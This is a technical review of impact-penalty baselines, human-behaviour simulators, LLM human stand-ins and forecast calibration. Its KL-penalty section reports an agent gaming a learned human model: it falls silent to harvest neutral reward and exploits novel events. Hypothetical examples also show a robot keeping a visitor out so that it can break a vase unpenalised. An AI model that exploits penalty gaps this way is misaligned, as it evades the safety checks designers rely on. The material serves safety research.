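Suppose the visitor drinks wine on one evening in five, breaks the vase on half of those evenings and never breaks it otherwise. The overall rate is 10%, which gives a variance of 0.09. For an observer who can't see what the visitor is drinking, all of that variance is chance. For an observer who can, the variance is 0.25 on wine evenings and zero on the others, which averages 0.05. The other 0.04 comes from whether the visitor is drinking wine, which this observer can see.

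Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with two overlapping groups of data points that separate completely once the learner measures a second feature. They add that extra features tend to increase ignorance, because the model has more to learn from the same data. A designer with a hundred recorded evenings now has only about twenty from which to estimate the accident rate with wine. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that both kinds of uncertainty depend on how one sets up the problem.

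*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) goes further and calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining, not a property of the world". *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise observes that a model with more hidden variables can turn apparent noise into structure. The first paper also names a further kind of uncertainty, about whether the analyst has the right variables and categories at all. If somebody brings a dog, for example, every model of the visitor may be useless.

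*It's all in your head* (2026) takes the subjectivist position that every probability is a degree of belief, whether the uncertainty comes from randomness or missing information. It relies on a theorem by the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. The theorem's simplest form applies to someone who thinks the order of an endless series of evenings carries no information. That person's beliefs must have the same form as uncertainty about a fixed but unknown accident rate. "The visitor's true rate" can then be a convenient way to describe those beliefs, without assuming that chances exist in the world.

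The vocabulary is also inconsistent, and *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought with conflicting definitions. In one of its examples, a learner has ruled out all but two models, one in which the event always happens and one in which it never does. The learner's ignorance is at its maximum if ignorance means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models remaining. The law of total variance measures ignorance as disagreement.

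Their review also raises the more practical worry that estimates of chance and of ignorance probably measure much the same thing, even though the formulas are meant to separate them. Mucsányi and co-workers computed both for image classifiers, using a wide range of methods, and found rank correlations between them of 0.8 to 0.999. The distinction is even less clear for a system that can ask questions. If a robot can ask the visitor about the wine, Kirchhof and his co-authors think that whether its uncertainty beforehand is chance or ignorance depends on whether it intends to ask. They would still keep the two terms, provided that each author defines them.

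Bickford Smith and his co-authors would rather replace them. They argue that one can divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts only after specifying a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting data. With limited data, mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. When they tested this estimate on models simple enough for exact calculation, it was sometimes far off.

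The policy for collecting data matters a lot for baselines. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that some ignorance remains however much of the usual data is collected. In his construction, a hidden fact has no effect on outcomes in the situation where all the training data are collected, but it fully determines the outcome in the situation where the prediction is needed. One observation from the second situation would remove the uncertainty, which no amount of data from the first can reduce.

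An inaction baseline concerns people who share a room with an idle robot, but the records could easily all come from homes without one. If visitors behave differently around a robot, these records do not show how, and collecting more of them will not help. A small share of relevant records helps, but slowly. Young shows that if only one record in a thousand comes from the relevant situation, the designer needs about a thousand records before their ignorance begins to shrink noticeably.

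Despite the dispute, the distinction still holds relative to a given set of measurements. *JUCAL* (2026) defines chance as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the exact probability of each outcome given the available measurements, though further measurements could reduce it. This definition is enough for a designer who states what the human model takes as input. If the input leaves out the wine, the visitor's chance of an accident is 10% and the two rival models differ on that figure, whereas if it includes the wine, they differ on two figures. The decomposition is well defined in both cases, although it may be hard to estimate from data.

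### Why a penalty might treat them differently

If chance and ignorance both spread out the baseline, there is a four-premise argument against basing the penalty on the combined distribution and not penalizing the agent for any outcome within it.

1. An agent should not pay for outcomes that would have occurred about as often without it.
2. Spread from chance consists of such outcomes. If the visitor's rate really is 10%, a hundred evenings without the robot would have produced about ten broken vases.
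3. Spread from ignorance need not. If the 15% model is wrong, the extra accidents it predicts would never have happened, however much credence the designer gave it.
4. An agent that maximises reward will exploit whatever the penalty leaves free, including outcomes that are free only because the designer was ignorant.

It follows that chance may widen the range of outcomes that cost the agent nothing, but ignorance may not.

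Suppose a penalty applies only to breakages above the baseline rate. A designer who thinks rates of 5% and 15% are equally likely uses the average, 10%. If the true rate is 5%, the robot can double the number of broken vases without penalty. A designer who knows nothing about the visitor, and considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, uses 50%. The robot may then break the vase every other evening. In these examples, the robot gets more freedom when its designer knows less, which would be strange for a safety measure.

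Premise 1 is open to doubt because it lets the robot's breakages substitute for the visitor's, a problem that needs a separate remedy. Premise 4 is an empirical claim about what optimisation does to an uncertain model, and some evidence supports it.

### Exploiting a model of a trusted person

The evidence comes from penalties for straying from a learned model of a trusted person. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum over actions of π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)), where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a and β(a) is the probability in the human model. An agent that always takes an action to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 22,000 therefore has a divergence of log 22,000, about 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

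Cohen and colleagues begin by observing that safety requires the model to cover what the person does and to give almost no probability to what the person never does, but training ensures only the first. Suppose a caretaker would never smash a vase, but the model has too little data to exclude it and gives it a 1% probability each evening. A robot that smashes the vase on 1% of evenings then has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the caretaker.

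Their main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that begins with every computable model of the person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any simple event that has never happened, such as the first evening with a piano in the room, each model has a twin that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the agent's reward. The twin's program is longer by Δ bits, which is the length needed to describe the event, the reward and one further number, plus a small constant. Both models fit the earlier records equally well, so the predictor has to keep giving the twin at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. When the piano arrives, the agent can pursue nearly the maximum reward for a total penalty of about Δ bits, no matter how the real person would have behaved.

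More training data barely helps. With more data, more of the simple events have already happened, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated event that hasn't. But Cohen and his co-authors prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

To test whether anything like this happens in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the human model for the penalty. Another small model rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies, scoring them from 0 to 1 and giving an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent had a fixed KL divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, which was 256 tokens (word fragments) long.

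With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used much of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which staying silent used little more because the model now predicted silence. The student fell silent too, and the agent kept receiving rewards of 0.5. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same thing with moderate success. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silences were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

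Cohen and his co-authors find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was much further from real teachers than from the model of them, as premise 4 predicts.

The experiment is suggestive but doesn't establish the whole argument. The 1-in-22,000 figure is a judgement about the training data rather than a count. The low penalty for silence may also partly reflect correct prediction, since a transcript that already contains several blank turns may well contain more. There were only seven runs, three with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. They also acknowledge that the experiment did not test one step of the theory, the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple.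 Finally, the penalty did not use an inaction baseline. A robot facing one can't make the simulated visitor clumsier, but it can save its riskier actions for a crowded party unlike anything in the records, when the human model gives the vase a low chance of surviving.

The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic human model. It keeps a set of the most credible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. Applied to the two models of the visitor, the rule gives a broken vase 5% and a whole one 85%, leaving a 10% chance of asking for help. Provided that the true model is in the set, any agent that stays within its KL budget relative to the pessimistic model also stays within it relative to the real person. Under a similar assumption, requests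 for help become rare over time. The proposal is supported by a proof but no experiments, because nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic model at a realistic scale.

### Objections to the argument

Bayesians have long argued that an agent forced to choose needs only the overall probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report this view and partly accept it. It is correct in the one-evening example if the penalty is on expected values, because the baseline is 10% and each action's penalty is the same whether the source is chance or ignorance. But they reply that many agents can wait or gather information before choosing. The theorem of Cohen and his co-authors provides a second reply, because it shows that a KL penalty can fail even with an ideal Bayesian predictor. A Bayesian could answer that the KL penalty is at fault because it is not a proper measure of harm, and the theorem does not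 settle that point.

A more damaging objection is that refusing to widen the range for ignorance can bring back the interference incentive. Suppose the designer cautiously penalises the robot for every breakage above 5%, but the visitor's true rate is 15%. A robot that does nothing then incurs an average penalty of 0.1 per evening, which it can avoid by keeping the visitor out. The narrow range protects the vase from the robot but puts the visitor's freedom to walk about at risk. Asking for help would avoid this, though it would take up some human time. Comparing action with inaction under each candidate model separately might also avoid it, since doing nothing then has zero penalty whichever model is right. Either way, premise 3 doesn't justify treating the lowest plausible accident rate as though it were known.

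Premise 2 also needs to be amended, because a robot can exploit chance too if it observes something the human model leaves out. Suppose the model leaves out the wine in the example of the visitor who has accidents only after drinking it. The penalty then allows a 10% risk of breakage every evening, but the robot can see when the visitor is sober and would break nothing. On those evenings it can keep the visitor out and break the vase itself with probability 10%, without incurring a penalty. About eighty of every hundred evenings are sober, so the robot breaks about eight vases. The visitor still breaks ten on the evenings with wine, which raises the total from ten to about eighteen.

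Only uncertainty that remains given everything the robot can observe can safely widen the range. The human model should therefore receive at least the robot's own observations. But a model with more inputs has more to learn, so the spread due to ignorance grows as the spread due to chance shrinks.

Lasting differences between people raise the same problem in a more ordinary form, because a household robot will soon recognise its regular guests. If one visitor in ten always breaks the vase and the rest never do, 10% is a fair baseline for a stranger. After one visit, the robot can tell which kind of guest it has, so the baseline should be either 0% or 100%. If the designer keeps using 10%, the robot can break the vase without penalty on one in ten of the evenings when a careful guest comes, because the baseline already includes that much damage from the guest.

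## Simulators that produce a spread of human behaviour

A baseline that reflects chance, ignorance and lasting differences between people requires a simulator that can run many times from the same starting situation and produce different behaviour. Each outcome should appear in proportion to its probability. The variety can come from random draws at each step, hidden types of person, several separately trained models or written descriptions of people. Many simulators combine these.

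### Where the variety comes from

The most direct method is for the simulator to sample every action from the probabilities in the human model. If the visitor passes close to the vase on 20% of evenings and breaks it on half of those evenings, the vase breaks in about 100 of 1,000 rollouts.

Many simulators have a temperature setting, T, that controls how varied the draws are. The simulator raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the 20% chance of passing close becomes 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or about 6%, and the vase breaks on 3% of evenings. At T = 2, the chance of passing close becomes one third, and the vase breaks on 17% of evenings. A designer who lowers the temperature to get less varied behaviour can therefore remove most of the accidents from the baseline.

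A mixture model adds hidden types. The simulator first draws a type k and then draws a course of action y from that type's own distribution, so that in situation s

p(y | s) = Σₖ wₖ(s) pₖ(y | s)

where wₖ is the probability of type k. For the visitor who always walks round the table, one type passes a metre to the left and the other a metre to the right, each with a weight of one half. The average path, straight through the table, gets almost no probability. The simulator again has to keep the type it has drawn, or the visitor could switch sides halfway and hit the table. Bishop's mixture density networks output the weights and the component distributions together, and *UniMM* (2025) applies mixture models to simulated road traffic.

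Several separately trained models can represent ignorance. Suppose the designer has records of 30 evenings with three accidents. For each network, she picks 30 evenings at random from the records, allowing repeats, and trains the network on them. The accident rates in these resampled records average 10%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, so the networks disagree about as much as the rival 5% and 15% models. About one resample in 24 contains no accidents, and a network trained on it may never break a vase. Each rollout uses one network throughout, as in the consistent variant that Chua and colleagues tested.

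With a language model, the designer can describe the person in words, such as "retired teacher, poor eyesight, visits on Sundays", and ask what this person does next. The description, often called a persona or profile, does the work of a hidden type. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, write the simulated population as an average over N profiles x₁ to x_N:

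P(y | s) = (1/N) Σᵢ P(y | s, xᵢ)

The population's answers can vary between profiles or within a single profile. If the model gives nearly the same answer for every profile, more profiles add very little variation.

### How the training loss sets the spread

All of these mechanisms can produce the wrong proportions. Their output depends largely on the loss, which is the number that training minimises.

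If the loss is squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome. This works when the outcome is whether a vase breaks, coded as 0 or 1, because the average is then the probability of breakage. It fails for a visitor's path round the table, because averaging paths that pass on the left with paths that pass on the right can give a path through the table.

Likelihood training instead uses a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Averaged over many evenings, this loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies, provided the model can represent them. A single bell curve can't represent two separate paths to the left and right of the table. The best-fitting curve is centred on the table, with a standard deviation of one metre. If anyone who comes within half a metre of the table's centre hits it, the simulated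 visitor hits it on 38% of evenings. A mixture of two bell curves, one for each path, avoids this problem.

Likelihood also penalises a model much more for leaving out outcomes that happen than for including outcomes that don't. When the vase breaks, a model that gave this a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9, against 2.3 for one that gave it the correct 10%. But giving 1% to something that never happens adds only 0.01 to the loss each evening. This is why Cohen and colleagues could assume that training makes a human model cover what people do but doesn't make it exclude what they would never do.

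A third family of losses draws N samples from the model and scores only the one nearest to the recorded outcome. Researchers adopted this "best of N" loss, also called the variety loss, because it stops the model from predicting only an average path. But it also leads the model to sample unlikely outcomes too often.

The vase shows how large the error can be. Suppose the model breaks the vase with probability p, and the loss is 1 if none of its N samples matches the real vase. All N samples miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ if the real vase is broken and pᴺ if it is whole, so the expected loss is

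0.1(1 − p)ᴺ + 0.9pᴺ

| Samples per evening (N) | Breakage rate with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 20 | 47% |

With one sample, the model does best by never predicting a broken vase. With two, it happens to learn the true rate of breakage. With twenty, it does best by predicting a broken vase on nearly half of all evenings, because with about ten samples of each outcome, at least one is very likely to match what actually happens.

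Thiede and Brahma (2019) studied continuous outcomes, such as positions, in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*. They proved that for large N the variety loss is smallest when the simulated distribution is approximately the square root of the true probability density, rescaled to add up to one. A spot where people stand nine times as often as another is then only three times as likely in the simulation. In one dimension, this happens because the nearest of N samples lies at a distance roughly proportional to 1/(N × density), so the model gains more by adding samples where it has few than where it already has many. To check the result, they took 50,000 points from a bell curve and compared them with samples of 256 from the same curve raised to various powers. The power 0.5 gave the lowest loss.

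Thiede and Brahma state the theorem for any number of dimensions, but extending the one-dimensional argument to d dimensions gives the power d/(d + 1) instead. The distortion may therefore be milder for paths that take many numbers to describe.

One of their remedies is to draw two samples and keep one only if the two nearly coincide, which squares the density. In the vase example with N = 3, the model breaks the vase 25% of the time. The vase is broken in both samples with probability 1/16 and whole in both with probability 9/16, so it is broken in one in ten of the kept samples, which is the correct rate. But two long trajectories seldom coincide, and squaring can overcorrect if training stopped before the model's density reached the square root of the true one. For long trajectories, they instead correct the distribution of positions at each time step separately, raising it to whichever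 power best fits the recorded positions. This improved the likelihood of recorded positions for highway vehicles and pedestrians, but it does not correct the paths they took to reach those positions.

### When simulated people react to one another

Suppose two guests have to pass a table with a one-person gap on either side. Each guest uses the left gap on half of all evenings, but they never collide, because the second guest sees which gap the first is using and takes the other. A simulator that draws the two paths independently gets each guest's frequencies right, but it sends both guests into the same gap on half of all evenings. To avoid this, the simulator has to move everyone by one small step, update the room and let each simulated person respond to it before the next step.

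This feedback also lets errors build up. If a simulated guest has a 1% chance at each step of doing something that no real guest would do, 55% of 80-step rollouts contain at least one such error, and with two guests 80% do. After the first error, everyone reacts to a situation that may be unlike anything in the training records. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that trajectory predictors trained only on recorded histories have limited ability to recover from such situations.

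Replaying recorded behaviour avoids invented actions, but the replayed people can't react to anything new. Montali and colleagues note that replayed drivers seem far more aggressive than real ones, because they stick to their recorded route even when another car is now in the way. Drivers simulated with simple distance-keeping rules instead give way too readily. For an impact penalty, a recorded evening is a fair sample of the baseline only if the robot was idle during the recording, and even then it can't be used to predict how the guests would respond once the robot acts.

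One badly simulated person can also distort the behaviour of the others. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had language models take part in an experiment in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product with a delivery delay. Some consumers know whether the product is good, and the others can infer from a long wait that informed buyers wanted it. Three of the smaller models, when playing informed consumers, chose the better-paying option only 39%, 69% and 70% of the time. The wait then revealed little about quality, so even a perfectly simulated uninformed consumer could have learned little from it.

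When people influence one another, a simulator that produces too little variety can predict a very different outcome, even if it gets the average person right. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites the threshold models of the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in which each person joins in once enough others have. Suppose the hundred guests at a large party have thresholds for dancing of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first guest starts dancing unprompted, the second follows, and eventually everyone dances, which puts the vase at risk. If every guest instead has the average threshold of about 50, nobody starts.

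### Thirty-two rollouts against one recording

The most developed public test of simulated people who react to one another is the Sim Agents Challenge, which the driverless-car company Waymo opened in 2023. Entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded traffic. For each scene, they must produce 32 simulations of the next eight seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, with up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Montali and colleagues define realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, so an entry that gives the same plausible future 32 times should score badly if real drivers could have done several things.

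Each scene has only one recorded future, so the challenge scores a simulator by how probable its 32 simulated futures make the recorded one. For each road user at each time step, the evaluator takes a feature such as speed, makes a histogram of its values in the simulated futures, and finds the probability that this histogram gives to the recorded value. *UniMM* lists the nine features: four describe motion, three describe closeness to other road users, including collisions, and two describe position relative to the road. According to *ECoSim* (2026), the evaluator averages the logarithms of these probabilities over time steps and road users, then takes a weighted average across the features.

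A single evening with a broken vase can't show whether the simulator's 10% was right. Over many evenings, a simulator in which the vase breaks at the true rate gets a better average score than one in which it breaks too rarely or too often. Waymo's test set has 44,920 scenes, enough to make this approach workable.

In 2026, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reported scores for several ways of training simulated drivers. Drivers that learned only by practising among copies of themselves scored 0.68. A regularised version, which used a little human data, scored 0.725, and more data hardly improved this. SMART, a model trained on 52 days of human driving, scored highest of those compared, at 0.755, but it collided more often and completed its tasks less often. The winning entry in 2023, the *Multiverse Transformer*, scored 0.5168, but the higher scores since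 then show progress only if the scoring has stayed the same.

SMART's result is less paradoxical than it looks, because a simulator can avoid all collisions by making everyone stand still. Montali and colleagues reject the collision rate as a measure of realism for this reason. A baseline needs accidents at the human rate, so a simulated driver that crashes too rarely or too often is unsuitable. Some researchers report such rates alongside the likelihood score. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), for instance, adds safety-related event rates and compares the real and simulated distributions of features.

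The challenge requires entrants to keep the model of other road users separate from the policy that drives the autonomous car, so that anyone can replace the driving policy. This separation suits impact penalties well, because a designer could put an idle robot into such a simulator to get the baseline and an active robot to get the outcome. But the challenge's scores don't directly test this use, because they compare rollouts only with what happened around the car on its recorded drive.

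The score also handles rare events poorly. An event with a 1% chance is missing from all 32 rollouts 72% of the time, so the histogram provides little information about it. And because each feature is scored separately at each moment, the score can fail to penalise a simulator that has the right mix of fast and slow drivers at every moment but makes each driver switch between the two.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

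Traffic models learn from hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes. Nobody has that many records of guests in living rooms. A language model is a possible substitute, because it has been trained on a great deal of text about people. Several recent studies have tested whether these models' answers vary as much as people's do.

Zhang and colleagues gave eleven models the instructions for nine published experiments in operations management, which studies topics such as stock control and supply chains. The larger models often reproduced the effects that the experiments had found, and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters reproduced seven of the nine. The full distributions of the models' responses matched the human ones much less well. In one experiment, participants decided how much of a high-profit product to order before they knew the demand. Human orders covered a wide range, while the orders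 from four of the strongest models, including GPT-4, were concentrated on a handful of values.

To find the source of the mismatch, they measured the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the simulated answers would have to move to match the human ones. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of this distance in four of the nine experiments. In two others, the difference in averages contributed more to the distance than the difference in spread.

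All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, but *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same narrowness in newer ones. Eight model configurations each simulated 536 students taking a fraction test that 536 real middle-school students had taken. On a scale where the real students' ability had a standard deviation of 1.00, seven of the eight simulated groups had standard deviations below 0.45, including one of 0.03.

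The prompt may partly explain this, since it asked for the answers of a typical examinee, and 536 typical students should resemble one another. The eighth configuration, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is more worrying. Its standard deviation was 0.96, almost the same as the real students', but 64% of its 536 simulated students answered everything correctly, and together they produced only five different sets of answers, compared with 267 from the real students. A designer who checked only the standard deviation would have concluded that this simulator was nearly perfect.

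Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies that used language models for social simulation and found that fewer than half assessed the variance of behaviour. Most of those that did found that the models' behaviour varied less than people's. In a number-guessing game, for example, GPT-4 often chose 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but rarely chose the numbers in between.

Simulating more people does not by itself eliminate a simulator's error. Wang and colleagues tested eleven models on questions about party preference, immigration and religion, and on public reactions to a company scandal. They measured error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. By this measure, a simulator in which the vase never breaks has an error of 0.1. Without profiles, the models' errors ranged from 0.13 to 0.83. With full profiles, the error fell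 as the number of simulated people rose, but it levelled off above zero at around 50 to 100 people. When they sampled the same numbers of real people's answers, the error kept falling towards zero. If a simulator's breakage rate is 5%, more rollouts will therefore make the estimate settle at 5%, whatever the true rate is.

A simulator that predicts individuals better does not necessarily predict the population better. As Wang and colleagues added details to the profiles, one kind of accuracy rose while the other fell in 26% of steps. On the immigration question, one such step made a Qwen model more accurate about individuals but raised the predicted share answering "quite good" from 35% to 44%, further from the true share of 31%. The vase example shows how this can happen. A simulator that predicts "whole" every evening is right 90% of the time. One that draws "broken" at random on 10% of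 evenings is right only 82% of the time, even though it is the only one of the two that gives the correct distribution. Choosing a human model by its accuracy on individuals can therefore favour the point prediction that a designer was trying to avoid.

### Describing a distribution instead of sampling it

A designer can also ask a language model for the probabilities directly. Huang, Diggans and colleagues did this with nine openly available models in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026). In each prompt, they described a traveller and a departure airport and asked for the probabilities of 300 possible destinations. When they repeated a prompt up to twenty times, the five most likely destinations soon stopped changing.

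Different models, however, gave very different distributions. Llama models of different sizes had the same five most likely destinations in fewer than 13% of cases. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.36 to 0.50 between these models, compared with 0.13 to 0.33 when the researchers changed the traveller or other details in the prompt. The study didn't compare the distributions with the behaviour of real travellers, but distributions this different can't all be close to the truth. If a penalty used one of these models for its baseline, the baseline would depend heavily on which model the designer chose.

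This disagreement is still useful, because a designer who gets breakage rates of 2%, 10% and 30% from three models learns not to trust any of them very far. The designer would learn less from agreement, since models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

A stated probability, such as "the vase breaks 10% of the time", also doesn't give a sequence of events in which a robot could intervene. It is enough only for a penalty that compares the expected number of broken vases. The designer could instead ask for probabilities at every step and use an ordinary random-number generator to make the draws. This would prevent the draws from bunching, but any errors in the stated probabilities would still build up from step to step.

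### Attempts to widen the spread

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to make a model's simulated behaviour more varied. Zhang and colleagues tried nine temperatures between 0.5 and 4.0 with various sampling rules on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which took more than four million interactions. Higher temperatures generally brought the model's distributions closer to the human ones, and the best settings reduced the Wasserstein distance by between 12% and 76%, depending on the experiment. But above a temperature of about 1.5, the model often failed to produce usable answers even after three attempts. The comparisons left out these failed runs, which partly accounts for the improvement at high temperatures.

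The best temperature also differed between experiments, and the researchers needed human data to find it. Raising the temperature makes every unlikely action more likely, including those that no human would take. For two outcomes with a true ratio of nine to one, a temperature of 2 gives three to one, the same square-root distortion that the best-of-N loss produces. This corrects a model that was too narrow by that amount, but otherwise adds a new error.

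Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model to explain its reasoning before it answers mostly moved the average and had much less effect on the spread. In a stock-ordering experiment, it raised the mean order under one payment scheme from 7.9 to 9.5 units, closer to the human figure, but in some other experiments it made the match worse. Careful reasoning can even remove the noisy, slightly irrational adjustments that make human behaviour varied.

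Profiles can add variety in a more principled way. Zhou and colleagues divided skill at fractions into five parts, each either mastered or not, which gave 32 possible profiles. They described each profile in plain language. In one condition, each skill had a 50% chance of being mastered. In another, they drew profiles in the proportions estimated for the real students.

| Model | No profile | Coin-toss profiles | Profiles in estimated proportions |
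|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (thinking) | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (thinking) | 0.22 | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Real students | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

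The figures are standard deviations of ability. Coin-toss profiles widened the spread in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, but even there they raised the number of different answer sets from five to 133. The spread stayed narrow for the weaker models. Even when the smaller Qwen model received a profile with all five skills, its simulated students performed only about as well as the average real student.

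The last column needs some caution because the researchers estimated the proportions from the same 536 students they then compared with the simulation. Better proportions also can't correct for a model that simulates the profiles inaccurately. DeepSeek's thinking version made students with a given profile too good at fractions, so when a third of the profiles had full mastery, its overlap with the real distribution of ability fell from 0.84 to 0.71.

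A profile's content matters more than its length. In the surveys that Wang and colleagues used, the most informative fifth of the personal attributes carried about half of the predictive information. A profile for the baseline should therefore prioritise whether the guest tends to bump into furniture over the guest's occupation. In a new setting, however, the designer may not know which facts are predictive, and the researchers needed people's real answers to find out.

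Another approach adjusts the simulated people until their combined behaviour matches known statistics. In *CityReal*, Bougie, Ye and Watanabe (2026) used a language model to simulate 3,000 residents of the Tokyo area, each with a short text, called an adapter, that influences their decisions. After a trial run, one language model compares the simulated population with real statistics and proposes a change for some group, and another rewrites the adapters of the people in that group. A search procedure tries many such changes and builds on the ones that score well. The score rewards reducing the mismatch and penalises implausible individuals and lost diversity. The system rejects adapters that contain exact times or words such as "always", so that adapters make some behaviour more likely without dictating it.

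Over two simulated months, the residents divided their time between activities much as respondents to a Japanese national survey did. Since the method steers residents towards population statistics, this match mainly shows that the steering works. In a harder test, residents built from the profiles of real survey respondents lived through three simulated weeks and then answered a question about their well-being. They predicted the respondents' answers with a score of 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for the best earlier agent-based simulator and 0.45 for XGBoost, a conventional statistical model trained on real activity and location data.

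Different populations can have the same totals. A search that matched only the 10% breakage rate on first visits could return either a population of slightly clumsy visitors or one with a few very clumsy ones. Statistics on repeated accidents by the same person would help distinguish the two, if such data existed.

### From single answers to whole evenings

Most of this evidence on language models concerns answers to questions, often a single answer per simulated person. An impact penalty needs a simulated person who acts for an entire evening, and sometimes over many visits. There are signs that this difference matters. In the operations-management experiments, which ran over several rounds, Zhang and colleagues noticed that simulated participants often responded to uncertainty by settling on one quantity and repeating it, while real participants kept adjusting, sometimes for no good reason.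 This "freezing" accompanied too narrow a spread, especially in auctions and in decisions about stock and capacity.

*CityReal* comes closer to what a baseline needs, because it runs for weeks or months and its simulated residents keep their intentions from one activity to the next. It is also meant to study a city under different scenarios, which is close to comparing a room with and without a robot's action. But much of the evidence for it is that it matches population totals, such as trips per hour, which doesn't show that its residents would respond to a change as real people would. Traffic simulators have a better record on physical interaction, but their main public test covers only eight seconds.

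Accidents are a further difficulty because people don't choose to have them. A language model asked what the retired teacher does next may well reply that she crosses the room and sits down, even if her profile describes her as very clumsy. The chance that her sleeve catches the vase depends on distances and speeds that this answer leaves out. A more promising design would use a language model to predict what a guest intends to do and a model trained on recorded movement to predict how they do it. The accident rate would come from the movement model. Its training recordings would still need to include some accidents, and if one happens every ten evenings, a month of recordings would contain only about three.

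Tests of single answers are most useful for ruling simulators out. If a model's answers to one question are already too similar, a designer has little reason to expect the right variety in the behaviour it simulates over an evening. Passing such a test shows much less, because a simulator can be right about a visitor's first action and wrong about everything that follows.

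## How to check that a predicted spread is right

The outcome of a single evening can't show whether a forecast of 10% was right, so a designer has to check a simulator by comparing many forecasts with their outcomes.

### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. A vase should break on about one in ten of the evenings for which the simulator predicts a 10% chance of it.

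To check the forecasts, the designer groups the evenings by forecast and compares each group's forecast with how often the vase broke. Comparing only the overall averages can miss errors. Suppose the simulator predicts 5% in homes where the true rate is 15%, and 15% in an equal number of homes where it is 5%. The average forecast and the average frequency are both 10%, although every forecast is wrong. The check also needs a lot of data. With a true rate of 10%, the frequency observed over 100 evenings has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and it takes 900 evenings to reduce this to one point.

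A calibrated forecast can still be wrong about every individual. In the mixed population, one visitor in ten always breaks the vase and the rest never do, so a forecast of 10% for everyone is calibrated even though no visitor has a 10% chance of breaking it. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call this a climatological forecast, like a weather forecast that always gives the long-run average. In their simulation of 10,000 forecasts, the climatological forecaster passed a standard calibration check, and so did two forecasters with deliberately distorted forecasts.

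They therefore also measure sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are, and recommend the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. In the mixed population, these forecasts give a 0% chance of a broken vase for careful visitors and 100% for clumsy ones, which the simulator can produce only if it is told which kind of visitor is coming. Sharpness is useful only with calibration, because a simulator in which the vase never breaks is as sharp as possible but wrong about clumsy visitors.

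### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, with lower numbers for better forecasts. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) call a rule proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected score.

The Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the predicted probability of breakage and x is 1 if the vase breaks and 0 if it doesn't. If the true rate is 10%, its expected value is

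0.1(1 − f)² + 0.9f² = 0.09 + (f − 0.1)²

which is lowest when f = 0.1. The logarithmic score, which is the loss that likelihood training minimises, is also strictly proper. The absolute error |f − x| is not.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | infinite | 0.100 |
| 2% | 0.096 | 0.409 | 0.116 |
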